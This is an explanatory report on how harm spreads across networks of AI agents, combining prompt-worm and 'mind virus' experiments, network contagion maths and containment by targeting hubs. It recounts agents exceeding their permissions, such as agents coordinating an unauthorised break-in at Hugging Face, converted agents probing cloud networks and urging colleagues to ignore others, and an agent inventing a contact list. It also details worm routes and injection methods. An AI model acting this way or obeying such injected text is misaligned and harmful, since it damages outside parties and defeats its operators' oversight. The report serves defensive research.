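# Containing the spread of harm across networks of AI agents, and relying on agents' own reports of their connections

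## What does it mean for harm to spread through a network of AI agents?

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, that can use tools and carries out tasks with little supervision. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, defines agents by a loop. The agent plans a step, acts on the plan (by searching the web, editing a file or sending an email, for example), observes the result and plans again. The model does the planning, and ordinary software around it turns its text into actions and feeds back the results. Many agents also keep a lasting memory, often a plain text file that they reread when a new session starts.

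A link is any route by which one agent's output becomes another's input, such as a message, a shared file or a forum, and an agent network is a set of agents together with their links. Companies still rarely build such networks on purpose. The firms that Reid and colleagues consulted in 2026 had many agents but seldom connected them, except in coding tools, where one agent assigns parts of a job to others. But assistants that serve different employees can read and edit the same documents, calendars and codebases, so a firm may have an agent network that nobody designed.

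### Why reading can turn into obeying

Prompt injection is text that an agent reads as data but obeys as an instruction. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of recruitment software that asks a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden a sentence telling the model to approve it. The model receives the recruiter's request and the CV as one run of text and predicts what should come next, so it sometimes approves the candidate. A programmer can tell a conventional database that a customer's entry is data, and the database will then never run that entry as a command. Language models offer no such guarantee, and David C thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for databases.

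Developers label the parts of a model's input so that the model can, in principle, distinguish its user's words from a web page. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested how well these labels work by wrapping identical passages in different labels and training a simple classifier to recognise each label from the model's internal activity. When the model was then given text whose style and label disagreed, the classifier's output followed the style. In the small open model studied most closely, the classifier gave text that sounded like the model's own reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning, even when the label attributed the text to the user. By the same mechanism, a model gives some of the user's authority to a sentence on a web page that sounds like a user's request.

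An injected command doesn't always work. Most of the models that Ye and colleagues tested ignored plain injected commands nearly every time. The probability of success depends on the model and the command's wording, and any account of spread has to start from that probability.

### One injection, three office agents

Suppose a firm runs three agents. The first reads mail sent to the public address and writes a daily summary into a shared folder. The second reads the summaries and draws up a task list. The third works through the list and has permission to make payments.

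An outsider sends a firm an email that contains, among ordinary sentences, an instruction to whatever AI reads it. The first agent will probably treat the instruction as content. If it obeys instead, it carries out some action and repeats the instruction in the summary it writes next. The second agent has never seen the email and reads only the summary, an internal file in the usual place and format. If it obeys too, it adds the instruction to the task list. The third agent, which can spend money, then finds what looks like one more task.

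The outsider could write to only one of the three agents but still reached the one that mattered. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) likewise notes that few agents in a team of coding agents interact directly with the outside world, so an attacker who wants to influence the others needs something that can spread from agent to agent.

The chain is also fragile, because each receiver has to both obey the instruction and pass it on. An agent that obeys without repeating the text suffers an ordinary prompt injection, and the harm stops there. But an agent that copies the instruction into its memory file may read it again in the next session, long after someone has deleted the email. The spread can also go unnoticed, because a log of any one agent shows it only reading one file and writing another.

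### Worms, false claims and bad habits

The office example describes a prompt worm, a prompt injection that also makes the agent pass it on to others. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) compares prompt worms with the computer worms they are named after. A computer worm exploits a bug, and fixing the bug makes the machine immune, whereas a prompt worm exploits an agent's readiness to follow instructions in text. Agents need that readiness to be useful, so defences lower the success rate at each hop without bringing it to zero.

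Worms differ in how much of the spreading the agents do themselves. In several earlier demonstrations, as Papadopoulos and colleagues point out, a shared memory stored the malicious text word for word and served it to the next agent, so the system's architecture did the copying. They studied agents that persuade each other instead. In one trial, the researchers assigned six agents a shared coding job and gave one of them a devotion to whale welfare and a drive to spread it. That agent could only send messages. The others took up the cause in their replies, set up a project to preserve whale sounds and wrote the cause into their memory files. The researchers call such "mind viruses" a real but currently limited risk.

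A second kind of spread involves no attacker and no hijacked agent. In mid-2025, four agents were organising an event in the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a digital workspace. Reid and colleagues recount that one of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a contact list of 93 people. Another agent, asked to look the list up, created an empty file with a suitable name, and every agent that later came across the file took it as proof that the list existed. The four spent four days searching for the list while humans repeatedly told them there was nothing to find. Wang and Saxena call this propagation without compromise and compare it to lawyers citing an invented legal precedent in good faith. Finding and isolating hijacked agents doesn't help here, because the agents repeating the claim are working normally on what they have read. Wang and Saxena conclude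 that the remedy has to act on the channel agents communicate through, for example by recording where each statement came from.

Repetition makes a false claim hard to correct. In *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems*, Chidichimo (2026) used logs of a simulated meeting-scheduling task in which hostile agents had falsely claimed that a participant was travelling all week. In 220 cases, agents that had accepted the claim were asked the question again. When they could see the full conversation, 58% of their answers were still false. Deleting the single most influential message lowered this to 50%, while deleting a selected group of messages lowered it to 2%. In 188 of the cases the supporting messages were interchangeable, so any one that remained could sustain the false belief. Silencing one contact therefore does little to help an agent that hears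 the same falsehood from several.

In the third kind, a way of behaving spreads between agents. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) describes agents that imitate one another until many of them follow the same harmful pattern, possibly without exchanging a message. Reid and colleagues cite a case that predates language-model agents. After German petrol stations adopted pricing software, margins in markets with two or three sellers rose by roughly 36%. The programs had no channel for talking to each other, but they were still linked because each could see the others' prices.

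The largest recent example did involve messages. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents used an unauthorised message board to coordinate a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Chidichimo cites an independent investigation that counted about 1,200 communicating agents, of which roughly 700 took part. These counts don't show how each agent came to join. Agents facing the same test might have come up with the same idea separately, in which case only part of the 700 would count as spread.

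The three kinds above spread through what agents read and see. Malware that uses a language model to break into computers spreads through security flaws instead, although the press may also call it an AI worm. It uses the model to plan its next intrusion and can infect computers whether or not any agent runs on them. The remedies are those of ordinary computer security.

### When one case becomes many

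An agent's contacts are the agents it has links to, and k is the number of contacts. A private message creates one contact. A post on a forum makes every agent that reads the forum a contact, so k can become large without anyone intending it. An agent with far more contacts than most is a hub.

The second quantity is the transmission probability, p: the chance that harm crosses one link from an affected agent to an unprotected one. For a worm, this is the chance that the receiver both obeys the text and passes it on. If every agent has the same number of contacts, the average number of further agents that each newly affected agent affects is

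R = k × p

Epidemiologists use the reproduction number, R, for the average number of new cases each case causes. An outbreak can grow only if R exceeds 1. If each agent has 4 contacts and a 0.2 probability of passing the harm to each of them, R is 0.8. One affected agent then leads on average to 0.8 new cases in the first round, 0.64 in the second and 0.51 in the third, and the total over all rounds is five agents, including the first. If each agent has 8 contacts and the transmission probability stays the same, R is 1.6. The first three rounds then bring an average of 1.6, 2.6 and 4.1 new cases, and the tenth brings about 110.

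Even when R is above 1, an outbreak may not grow, because R is an average and the first few agents may happen to resist. Wang and Saxena give the standard formula for this, which implies that with 8 contacts and p = 0.2, about three in ten outbreaks die out by chance. They also show that a realistic case can lie close to the threshold. If p were 10.7%, the lowest rate at which injections succeeded against a current frontier model in the tests they use, a channel with nine readers would have an R of 0.96 and a channel with ten readers an R of 1.07. They treat such rates as upper limits for p, since the tests recorded whether the model obeyed the injection and not whether it passed the text on.

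The formula treats each transmission as independent and each contact as still unaffected, which holds only early in an outbreak. Its p must also cover the whole time during which an agent can pass the harm on. *AgentWorm* (2026), a study of attacks that copy themselves across agent platforms, uses the same product but counts new cases per round of interaction, and assumes that operators clean up 5% of affected agents in each round. An affected agent then stays affected for 20 rounds on average, so even if it affects only 0.1 others per round, it affects about two in all and the outbreak grows. Networks in which a few agents have most of the contacts need a different calculation, because the average k can then be badly misleading.

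### Choosing whom to protect

An operator can bring R below 1 directly by protecting agents, so that they neither catch the harm nor pass it on, or by quarantining them, which cuts their links for a time. If the operator protects a share of the agents at random, R falls by that share, so an outbreak with R = 1.6 stops growing once more than three in eight agents are protected. That is a large part of any network, and treating each agent costs money or makes it less useful.

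A targeted intervention protects agents chosen for their place in the network. This helps little when all agents have the same number of contacts. But when one agent writes to forty others and most write to three, protecting the hub closes many more routes than protecting an agent picked at random. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) notes that minor changes in how agents connect can dramatically change the behaviour of a whole group. This sensitivity is a danger, but targeting also relies on it.

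Somebody must know which agents are the hubs. *Looking Forward* (2025), a paper on the reliability of AI agents, calls for mapping the links between agents to allow targeted interventions and find vulnerable points early. The map can draw on self-reported connectivity, which is what an agent or its operator declares about the agent's own contacts, or on observed connectivity, which is the links that someone else has recorded, for instance in message logs.

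Within one organisation, which can log every exchange, observing agents' connections will often be better than asking agents to report them. Between organisations, observation is mostly unavailable. Reid and colleagues write that the infrastructure for mapping which agents influence which does not currently exist in open environments, where agents meet on the public internet and no one is in charge. The remaining option there is to ask the agents about their connections.

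Agents and their operators can misreport connections by accident. An agent that writes to a shared folder may have no record of who reads it, and a list of contacts can become outdated within months. An operator may also misreport on purpose to keep its busiest agent from being restricted. If an agent has been hijacked, the injected text that steers its other output can also steer its answer about its contacts. How well can a targeted intervention contain harm when it relies on reports that may be incomplete, outdated or false?

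## How readily do harmful instructions spread between agents today?

Researchers built the first prompt worms in 2024. *Here Comes The AI Worm* introduced Morris II, a self-copying prompt aimed at AI email assistants. The same year, Prompt Infection passed malicious text between cooperating agents, and Agent Smith passed a doctored image between simulated agents that could process images.

The 2026 experiments use newer models and, in some cases, software that people actually run. Their estimates of the transmission probability, p, range from zero to more than 90%. p depends heavily on the model, how the text arrives, how many times the sender tries and whether the receiving agent has other work to do.

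### A worm on a widely used agent platform

The most detailed measurements come from *AgentWorm*, whose attack was originally called ClawWorm. The attack targeted OpenClaw, an open-source program that people run on their own machines to connect an agent to their messaging apps. OpenClaw had more than 40,000 active installations in April 2026. An OpenClaw agent rereads a set of instruction files at the start of every session, and it can edit those files. It gives any text in them about as much authority as its owner's instructions.

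The researchers ran several unmodified copies of OpenClaw on one machine, connected only through a simulated chat channel. They planted the worm in one agent by hand and then let the agents talk. They counted a trial as successful if the receiving agent wrote the worm's text into its instruction file, carried out the harmful command after a restart and passed the text on when it next answered an ordinary request. The harmful commands collected details about the computer, wasted its resources or fetched further instructions from a website. Across five models, three routes and three commands, 63% of 2,250 trials succeeded.

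| Model | Success at first attempt | Success within three attempts | Agent passed the text on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 62% | 84% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 78% | 89% |
| GLM-5 | 48% | 56% | 63% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 46% | 56% | 64% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 22% | 40% | 55% |

Much of the spread depended on repetition. The affected agent could make up to three attempts on each target, and each attempt could last eight turns of conversation. For agents that see a message once in a busy forum, the rate of spread is probably closer to the first-attempt figures, and may well be lower.

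More agents passed the worm on than completed all three steps, because some forwarded it but refused to run its harmful command. Kimi-K2.5 often let the worm's text into its instruction file and then blocked the command at the next start. *AgentWorm* calls such agents asymptomatic carriers. They count as affected for containment, and an operator who looks only for damage will miss them.

The route also made a large difference. When the affected agent recommended an add-on package from OpenClaw's public marketplace, 82% of trials succeeded, compared with 55% when it sent the worm's text directly in a message and 51% when it shared a web address. GLM-5 resisted most direct messages (39% succeeded) but accepted the packages in 90% of trials. A marketplace therefore belongs on any map of the links between agents, because a message log would show the recommendation but not the harmful text inside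 the package.

In chains of up to five hops, the worm travelled an average of 4.8 hops through packages and 3.0 through direct messages. Each agent in a direct-message chain had to reproduce the text itself, and the wording gradually softened from an order by a "coordinator" to a suggestion from a peer. At the measured rate of 74% per hop, a direct-message worm has about a 22% chance of surviving five hops, compared with about 82% for packages at their measured rate of 96%.

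In all 90 further trials, the text was still in the agent's instruction file after five restarts, and no agent removed it unprompted. The chain and restart tests ran on Minimax-M2.5, the most compliant of the five models, so they show what would happen in a receptive network. All the tests used OpenClaw's default settings. An optional isolation setting stopped the attack, but none of the public deployments the researchers examined had switched on the controls that could break the cycle.

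### What five contacts per agent would mean

*AgentWorm* then projects an outbreak across 40,000 agents that each exchange messages with five others per round. The paper uses R0 here for two different quantities, one roughly eight to ten times as large as the other.

The smaller quantity is the number of new cases per round, which is 5 × 0.84 = 4.2 for Minimax-M2.5 and 5 × 0.40 = 2.0 for Kimi-K2.5. The larger quantity, which is closer to the usual reproduction number, is the rate of spread divided by the rate at which operators clean up affected agents. It lies between 21 and 32.

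But the larger figure applies only if an agent meets new contacts in every round. An agent that always talks to the same five can affect at most five, however long it stays affected, and it normally caught the worm from one of them. If it tries each of the other four once, the first-attempt rates give an R of about 2.5 for Minimax-M2.5 and 0.9 for Kimi-K2.5, so an outbreak among Kimi agents would tend to die out. Both values are slightly too low because the first-attempt rates leave out the carriers. If the agent tries each of the four three times, R for Kimi-K2.5 rises to 1.6 and the outbreak can grow.

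The published projection uses the more pessimistic assumption. If operators clean up 5% of affected agents per round, a population of Minimax agents comes close to its plateau within seven or eight rounds, and even a population of Kimi agents settles with about 95% affected. If operators clean up half per round, between 37% and 58% remain affected, depending on the model. These levels stay high partly because the projection assumes that every cleaned agent can catch the worm again. Operators who also protected the agents they cleaned would do better.

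The projection also assumes that every agent runs the same model and has the same number of contacts. Real installations run a mixture of models, and a few agents belong to far more channels than the rest. Neither the 95% nor the 0.9 is a forecast for OpenClaw, since nobody has published how its agents connect.

### Causes that agents pass on in their own words

A worm that must be copied exactly is fairly easy to search for. In two settings, Papadopoulos and colleagues studied a vaguer target, the goals and beliefs that agents persuade each other to adopt.

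One was the team of six coding agents in which the whale-welfare cause took hold. The researchers tried two harmless causes (whale welfare and the welfare of AI systems) and two harmful ones (the supremacy of one country and the supremacy of AI over humans). They used an automated search to find opening instructions that spread well, so their results apply to a persistent attacker rather than a stray remark. They counted an agent as affected only if its final memory file contained a clear argument for the cause.

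Harmless causes spread on almost every model tested. AI supremacy spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. The converted agents seldom did anything drastic, though in one of 20 trials on Gemini 3 Flash they began probing the cloud network around their test environment. Much more often they discussed converting or "purging" colleagues who hadn't joined, and one told another to ignore or overwrite whatever an unconverted agent sent. Affected agents can therefore try to change the links between agents, which complicates any containment plan that starts from a fixed map of those links.

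How the agents were linked affected how well causes spread, even in a team of six. The causes spread well when the first agent could message everyone. Adoption dropped sharply when it could message only one colleague, who could message the other four, because that colleague usually failed to pass the cause on. A single unreceptive agent in that position could therefore shield the other four. Part of the drop may come from the method, since the search had tuned the instructions for the fully connected team.

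The other setting simulated brief online meetings between strangers. After two agents exchanged messages, the researchers erased the conversation, so only the files on each agent's computer carried over to its next meeting. They followed these chains of meetings for up to ten hops.

Beliefs changed as they passed between agents. In one chain, a message about the dominance of the American technology industry turned into a remark about the type of processor and operating system that the agents were running on. The diluted version spread just as readily as the original. A filter for the original claim would have missed it, though the diluted version was also less harmful. The researchers also obtained versions that kept their content over many hops, mostly ones that agents copied word for word, which agrees with what *AgentWorm* found about packages and direct messages.

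They also tested five instructions to perform an action. Four spread on both Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash: to leave an advertisement for a cryptocurrency in a file, to secretly alter a programmer's saved work, to delete files from the user's home folder, and to install software from an unknown source. The fifth, to leak secrets, failed completely on Claude Haiku 4.5 and had some success on Gemini 3 Flash.

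In these tests, the agent that the researchers had set up by hand passed the instruction on in 61% of meetings. Of the agents that picked it up from another agent, 88% stored it in their main instruction file and passed it on 55% of the time. The other 12% stored it in a different file and passed it on only 17% of the time, mostly because they never mentioned it at their next meeting. The weighted average of these two groups gives a p of about 50%, so an outbreak could grow if each agent met more than two others. Even when the sender had the instruction in its main file, about half of the failures happened because it didn't raise the subject, and the rest because the receiver declined.

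### Immunity to one payload says little about the next

Some of the better models resist harmful instructions. In the chain of strangers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was completely immune. An agent running it deleted the planted instruction from its own file and warned the other agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro also resisted strongly, but less so when its instruction file was blank.

GPT-5.4 fits the pattern less well. It was immune to AI supremacy in the coding team, but roughly as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 to the four actions in the chain. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that capability alone predicts resistance poorly. All of these models now have successors, and a rate measured on one model with one payload can't be applied to the next model. Any figure for p should come with the model, payload and setting used to measure it.

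The rates also depended on the agent's circumstances. Agents with a blank instruction file and nothing to do picked up the instructions most easily. Agents with a coding task spread them less because affected agents focused on the task and failed to pass the message on. Telling agents that they were on a social network made them more suspicious of what they read there, which substantially reduced the spread.

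Adding one paragraph to the receiving agent's standing instructions had the largest effect. The paragraph warned about "mind viruses", ideas that try to spread themselves, and it stopped the spread almost entirely, even when the researchers reran their automated search specifically to defeat it. In many meetings, the warned agent also persuaded the affected agent to delete the harmful instruction.

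This intervention takes very little effort, but it deserves some caution. The warning describes exactly the kind of message the experiment then sends. A false claim that agents repeat in good faith, like the invented contact list in the AI Village, doesn't look like a message designed to spread. The meetings were also short and involved two agents at a time, so they provide little evidence about whether an agent still heeds one paragraph after weeks of accumulated notes and messages.

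### A message relayed on a live platform

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes a test in conditions closer to ordinary use. Microsoft ran an internal platform with more than 100 agents, using OpenAI models from GPT-4o to the GPT-5 class. Each agent acted for a real person, ran every few minutes and could post in a forum, send direct messages, make appointments and trade. The agents had been interacting for weeks when the testers began.

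The testers sent one agent a message, framed as a relay game, with instructions to return private data about its owner's wallet, choose another agent from the directory and forward the instructions. All six agents in the test group did so. The message then came back to the first agent and kept circulating for more than twelve minutes, until the agents reached their action limits. It used more than 100 model calls, which the platform billed to the agents' owners.

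Six out of six is a high rate, but the test group was a small part of the platform, and the post gives no rate over repeated trials. Each agent forwarded the message to only one other, so R could not exceed 1. The test showed that the message could keep passing from agent to agent, but not that it could reach a growing number of agents at each step. The agents chose their own targets from a directory, so the path wasn't set in advance, and a map of past conversations could have missed every link.

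In another of Microsoft's tests, the testers manipulated one agent into posting a false claim that another was behaving suspiciously, then prompted a few more to support the post. It drew 299 comments from 42 agents, some of which invented supporting evidence. The accusing agent wrote 108 of the comments. Because the testers prompted several agents, the accusation can't be said to have spread to all 42 from one source. The case does show how a single post on a forum with upvotes can reach dozens of agents.

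In a further test, three fake accounts with official-sounding names contacted agents about a nonexistent audit, each naming the other two as people who could confirm it. One agent listed five of its real message partners, with a summary of each conversation and the number of messages. Another added text from the attackers to its own standing instructions. Agents will evidently report their connections when asked, even to unauthorized people.

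### OpenAI's self-copying injections

On 25 September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had found prompt injections that make an agent reproduce them. CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), which quotes OpenAI's post at length, reports that the company found them in June while training GPT-5.6 to resist attacks. OpenAI used GPT-Red, a model trained to invent prompt injections, and rewarded it for injections that also got the target to repeat them where others would see them.

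In the simplest example, a user asked an agent to answer an email from a personal trainer's assistant. The agent obeyed instructions hidden in the email. It replied in Spanish and quoted the entire email, which sent the instructions back to the trainer's assistant. In other examples, an agent deleted a folder of reports and then copied the attack into a file, or removed a security check from software. The email and file examples ran on research versions of GPT-5.4-mini, and an example in which an agent was led through a series of Slack messages ran on GPT-5.5.

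The headlines about AI worms overstated the finding. Cross (2026) points out in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* that the published examples show one agent reproducing the text, but not a second agent reading the copy and reproducing it again. They therefore establish one hop and leave p for the next hop unmeasured. OpenAI saw no effects outside simulated tools.

OpenAI now includes self-copying among the attacks it trains its models against. It calls GPT-5.6 Sol its most robust model to prompt injection so far and reports a sixfold drop in failures, in its own tests, on its hardest benchmark of direct injections. The benchmark measures whether a model obeys an injection, not whether it passes one on. If the improvement carries over to injections in emails and files, p for these models should be well below the rates in the older experiments.

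### Seven hundred agents without an injected instruction

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 involved far more agents than any of these tests. OpenAI and two independent research firms published technical reports on it on 26 August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted more than 70,000 messages and files on the unauthorised board, or nearly 60 for each of the roughly 1,200 agents that used it.

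The share that joined the attack, a little under 60%, isn't a transmission rate like those above, because some agents may have joined without prompting from the others. To estimate p, investigators would have to compare agents that had read a call to join with agents that hadn't.

The incident shows that a developer can be honest and still be wrong about which of its agents are connected. OpenAI intended to keep these agents isolated from one another, so if anyone had asked beforehand, it could honestly have said that none were connected.

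### Has a prompt worm spread in the wild?

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have publicly documented a prompt worm that spread from agent to agent outside a test. The success rates for *AgentWorm*, the mind viruses and OpenAI's injections were all measured in laboratories. Microsoft's relay ran on a live internal platform with real users, but testers designed it. The Hugging Face break-in was real and harmed an outside company, but nobody has identified any injected text in it.

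Papadopoulos and colleagues looked for worms on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that had tens of thousands of participants at its peak. They found several attempts but no evidence of a very successful one. Their own experiments suggest why. Their search for infectious posts failed on a local copy of the site because the agents distrusted what they read there and unrelated posts diluted the message. They achieved moderate spread on Gemini 3 Flash only by adding conventional malware that rewrote the agent's files directly.

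Several real attacks have been described in similar language. SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* covers Mini Shai-Hulud and Miasma, self-spreading malware that struck software developers in May and June 2026. The first wave compromised more than 170 software packages. The malware used the configuration files of AI coding assistants to get more chances to run, but it spread through infected packages, not by persuading agents to repeat a text.

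The closest case to an outbreak may be one that the security company Symantec caught with a decoy. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* describes a malicious agent that searches for exposed AI systems, talks them out of their safety rules and uses them to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency. The agent's instructions included tools for finding more such systems. Symantec recorded over 127,000 requests to its decoy but didn't say how many systems the agent had taken over. The article also doesn't establish that any captured system went on to capture another, which an outbreak would require.

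Anthropic's warning about AI worms also concerns malware, not prompt worms. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026) reports the company's estimate that small models may within months be able to copy themselves between poorly secured household devices. Anthropic projected this from one past network of hijacked devices and calls the estimate rough.

The lack of documented cases may be partly because spread is hard to see from any single agent, a problem Microsoft Research also observed on its platform. Researchers could search Moltbook's posts because they are public, but outsiders cannot search a company's inboxes and shared folders, so a small outbreak there could easily have gone unreported.

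## How do the connections between agents decide whether an outbreak grows?

Harm that crosses about one link in ten, close to Wang and Saxena's 10.7% for a current frontier model, can die out quickly in one network and spread widely in another with the same number of links. The formula R = k × p can't show this difference because, like the *AgentWorm* projection, it assumes that every agent has the same number of contacts. In a real firm, one scheduling assistant may exchange messages with everyone while most agents deal with three or four others.

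The formula also needs a correction, because every affected agent after the first caught the harm from one of its k contacts and can pass it only to the other k − 1. If all agents have the same number of contacts, R is therefore p × (k − 1) once an outbreak is under way.

### Why hubs count for more than their number

Harm travels along the links between agents, so it is more likely to reach agents with more contacts. Harm is ten times as likely to next reach an agent with 40 contacts as an agent with 4, because ten times as many links lead to the first agent. In general, the chance that the next agent reached has k contacts is the share of agents with k contacts, multiplied by k and divided by the average number of contacts.

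That agent then has k − 1 contacts left to affect. Averaging k − 1 over all the agents that the harm might reach gives the mean of k × (k − 1) divided by the mean of k. Multiplying by p gives

R = p × [(mean of k² ÷ mean of k) − 1]

Squaring each agent's number of contacts and averaging the results gives the mean of k². Squaring gives hubs a great deal of weight, because they are both more likely to catch the harm and able to pass it to more agents. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026) identifies the quantity in square brackets as what controls spread in the standard theory of cascades on networks.

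### An example network

The example from here on is a network of 1,000 agents, of which 950 have 4 contacts each and 50 are hubs with 40 each. The average number of contacts is 5.8 and the mean of k² is 95.2, so R is about 15.4 × p. The table compares this network with one in which every agent has 6 contacts.

| | Example network | Every agent has 6 contacts |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of contacts | 5.8 | 6 |
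| R | 15.4 × p | 5 × p |
| Value of p above which an outbreak can grow | 0.065 | 0.2 |
| R when p = 0.1 | 1.54 | 0.5 |

The example network has slightly fewer links, yet an outbreak can grow in it at a third of the transmission probability. An operator who knew only the average number of contacts would calculate R = 0.48 at p = 0.1 and wrongly conclude that the network was safe. Wang and Saxena's 10.7% lies between the two thresholds, so the arrangement of the links alone would decide whether an outbreak could grow.

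The hubs make up 5% of the agents but hold 34% of all link ends. At p = 0.1, an affected hub passes the harm to 3.9 others on average, while an affected ordinary agent passes it to 0.3. Most outbreaks in the example network therefore stay small unless they reach a hub early. The standard calculation for such networks gives a large outbreak in roughly 11% of cases when the harm starts at an ordinary agent and in about 70% when it starts at a hub. A large outbreak affects about 14% of the agents, including most of the hubs.

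### The same contact counts can give different values of R

The derivation assumes that agents have different numbers of contacts but otherwise link at random. It also assumes few loops, so two contacts of the same agent are rarely contacts of each other. Loops waste transmissions because several affected agents try to affect the same one. In a network as small as the example, about a dozen of each hub's 40 contacts would be other hubs, so the hubs share contacts and the figure of 15.4 is slightly too high.

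Random linking is the more important assumption. If the 50 hubs linked only to one another, harm that reached them would have an R of about 39 × p and could keep spreading at p = 0.03, although it could never leave the group. If the hubs linked only to ordinary agents, R for the whole network would be about 8.6 × p, and an outbreak with p = 0.1 would die out. Every agent has the same number of contacts in both cases as in the example, so an operator can't determine R from contact counts alone and also needs some idea of who the contacts are.

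A complete map of the connections allows a better calculation, which uses every link and so doesn't need to assume that agents link at random. Each agent starts with the number 1 and, at each step, takes the sum of its contacts' numbers as its new number. After many steps in a connected network, the total grows by a nearly constant factor per step, called the network's largest eigenvalue. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026) shows that, in its model of a false claim spreading between agents, the outbreak can grow when p multiplied by this eigenvalue exceeds 1.

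The two methods give slightly different results. If all agents have k contacts, the largest eigenvalue is k, whereas the earlier formula gives k − 1. The eigenvalue is larger because Niu and colleagues treat the states of neighbouring agents as independent, so their calculation doesn't exclude the agent the harm came from. For the example network, the eigenvalue is about 16.4, which puts the threshold at 0.061 instead of 0.065. The choice of method doesn't matter much when p is known only to within a factor of two.

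Links between agents also often run one way. An agent can relay harm only if it both reads from and writes to other agents. One that reads forty feeds and writes to nobody can easily catch harm but can't pass it on. The dangerous hubs read from many agents and write to many, so a single count of contacts per agent can fail to distinguish them from agents that only read or only write.

### Experiments with different network shapes

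Several research groups have connected language models in networks of different shapes. Most of the networks are tiny, and no experiment measures R, as defined here, with live models and hundreds of agents. The experiments do show whether an agent's position matters when the agents are language models rather than the identical units assumed in a formula.

Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, had six agents discuss multiple-choice questions for ten rounds. One agent was an attacker that defended a randomly chosen wrong answer. They measured how often the other agents that started with the right answer ended with a wrong one, using only questions that the group answered correctly without an attacker. In a star, where every agent talks only to one central agent, the rate was 0.65 with the attacker in the centre and 0.24 with the attacker at the edge. When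 all six agents talked to each other, it was 0.33. These rates are averages over six language models and two sets of questions, and the three arrangements ranked in the same order across the models.

Besides having five contacts, the attacker in the centre was the only agent the others heard from, so no one could contradict it. In the complete network, the attacker also had five contacts, but each of them also heard from four honest agents, and the attacker succeeded half as often. An agent's power to spread a false answer therefore depends partly on how many other contacts its listeners have. The formula for R leaves this out because it gives every link the same p.

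Their mathematical model suggests that the difference grows with network size. If every agent pays equal attention to all its contacts, the influence of an attacker at the edge of a star or in a complete network shrinks towards zero as agents join. The influence of an attacker at the centre of a star doesn't, because each new agent also listens only to the centre. The experiments compared groups of four, six and eight agents, so the prediction for large networks comes only from the model.

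Niu and colleagues connected six agents running Grok 4.3 in three networks, with 2, 4 or 5 contacts per agent, and planted a false claim in one agent. On average, 0.67, 1.33 and 1.67 of that agent's contacts accepted the claim. That is a third of its contacts in each network, so the increase came entirely from the number of contacts, as k × p predicts.

But the design made this result almost certain. The researchers showed each agent a reliability score for its own information and a score of 0.80 for the false claim, and every agent followed the higher score. Two of the six agents had scores below 0.80, and they accounted for the constant third. The experiment confirms that the arithmetic holds when agents follow a fixed rule, but it doesn't estimate p for ordinary conversation.

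It also shows how spread can level off. In the 12 tasks that the researchers followed to the end, the share of the other five agents that accepted the claim rose from 20% with 2 contacts to 33% with 4, and stayed at 33% with 5 because the claim had already reached every agent that would accept it.

*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026) reports a reproduction number of 1.08 for false claims among six agents without defences, and 1.21 for the network type with the most unequal numbers of contacts. The higher value for the unequal network agrees with the theory. But with six agents, no hub can have more than five contacts, and values so close to 1 are weak evidence of whether a claim would keep spreading in a large population.

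### Hubs and the overturning of a convention

*Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) simulates up to 100,000 agents, so size is less of a problem. Pairs of agents repeatedly try to agree on one of two words, and each agent remembers its last five encounters. Querying a model for every encounter would have cost too much, so the researchers used tables from earlier work that record how four models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, QwQ-32B and Phi-4) respond to each possible memory.

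One study started with populations of 10,000 agents that had settled on one of two words, then replaced some of them with agents that always used the other. It measured the smallest share of these committed agents that could overturn the convention in at least half of the runs. In the network with the most unequal numbers of contacts, the median share was 3% if the committed agents were those with the most contacts, 16% if they were chosen at random and 35% if they were those with the fewest contacts. In a network with nearly equal numbers of contacts, the shares were 6%, 13% and 15%. In every condition, the share was smallest for the agents with the most contacts and largest for those with the fewest.

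The committed agents hold a fixed position and repeat it, without using prompt injection, so the result is relevant to bad habits and false claims as well as worms.

In the simulations, most models' conventions were easier to overturn in sparse networks when the committed agents were placed at random. To overturn Phi-4's preferred word, committed agents had to make up 29% of the population when any agent could meet any other, but 13% when each agent had four fixed contacts. Llama showed the opposite pattern, with 24% in the first case and 31% in the second. In a sparse network, a few committed agents can make up most of what one agent hears, with no wider majority to correct that agent. An operator who removes links to stop a worm may therefore make the population easier to sway through persistent repetition.

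### Links that cost an agent nothing, and links that share its attention

The formula for R also assumes that an agent with more contacts sends more. This is true of an agent that copies every message to its whole list, but not of one that sends ten messages a day and must choose who receives them. Niu and colleagues prove that if each agent has a fixed total output to divide among its contacts, and all agents are equally receptive, the number and arrangement of the links have no effect on the threshold. Adding a contact weakens each existing link by the same proportion.

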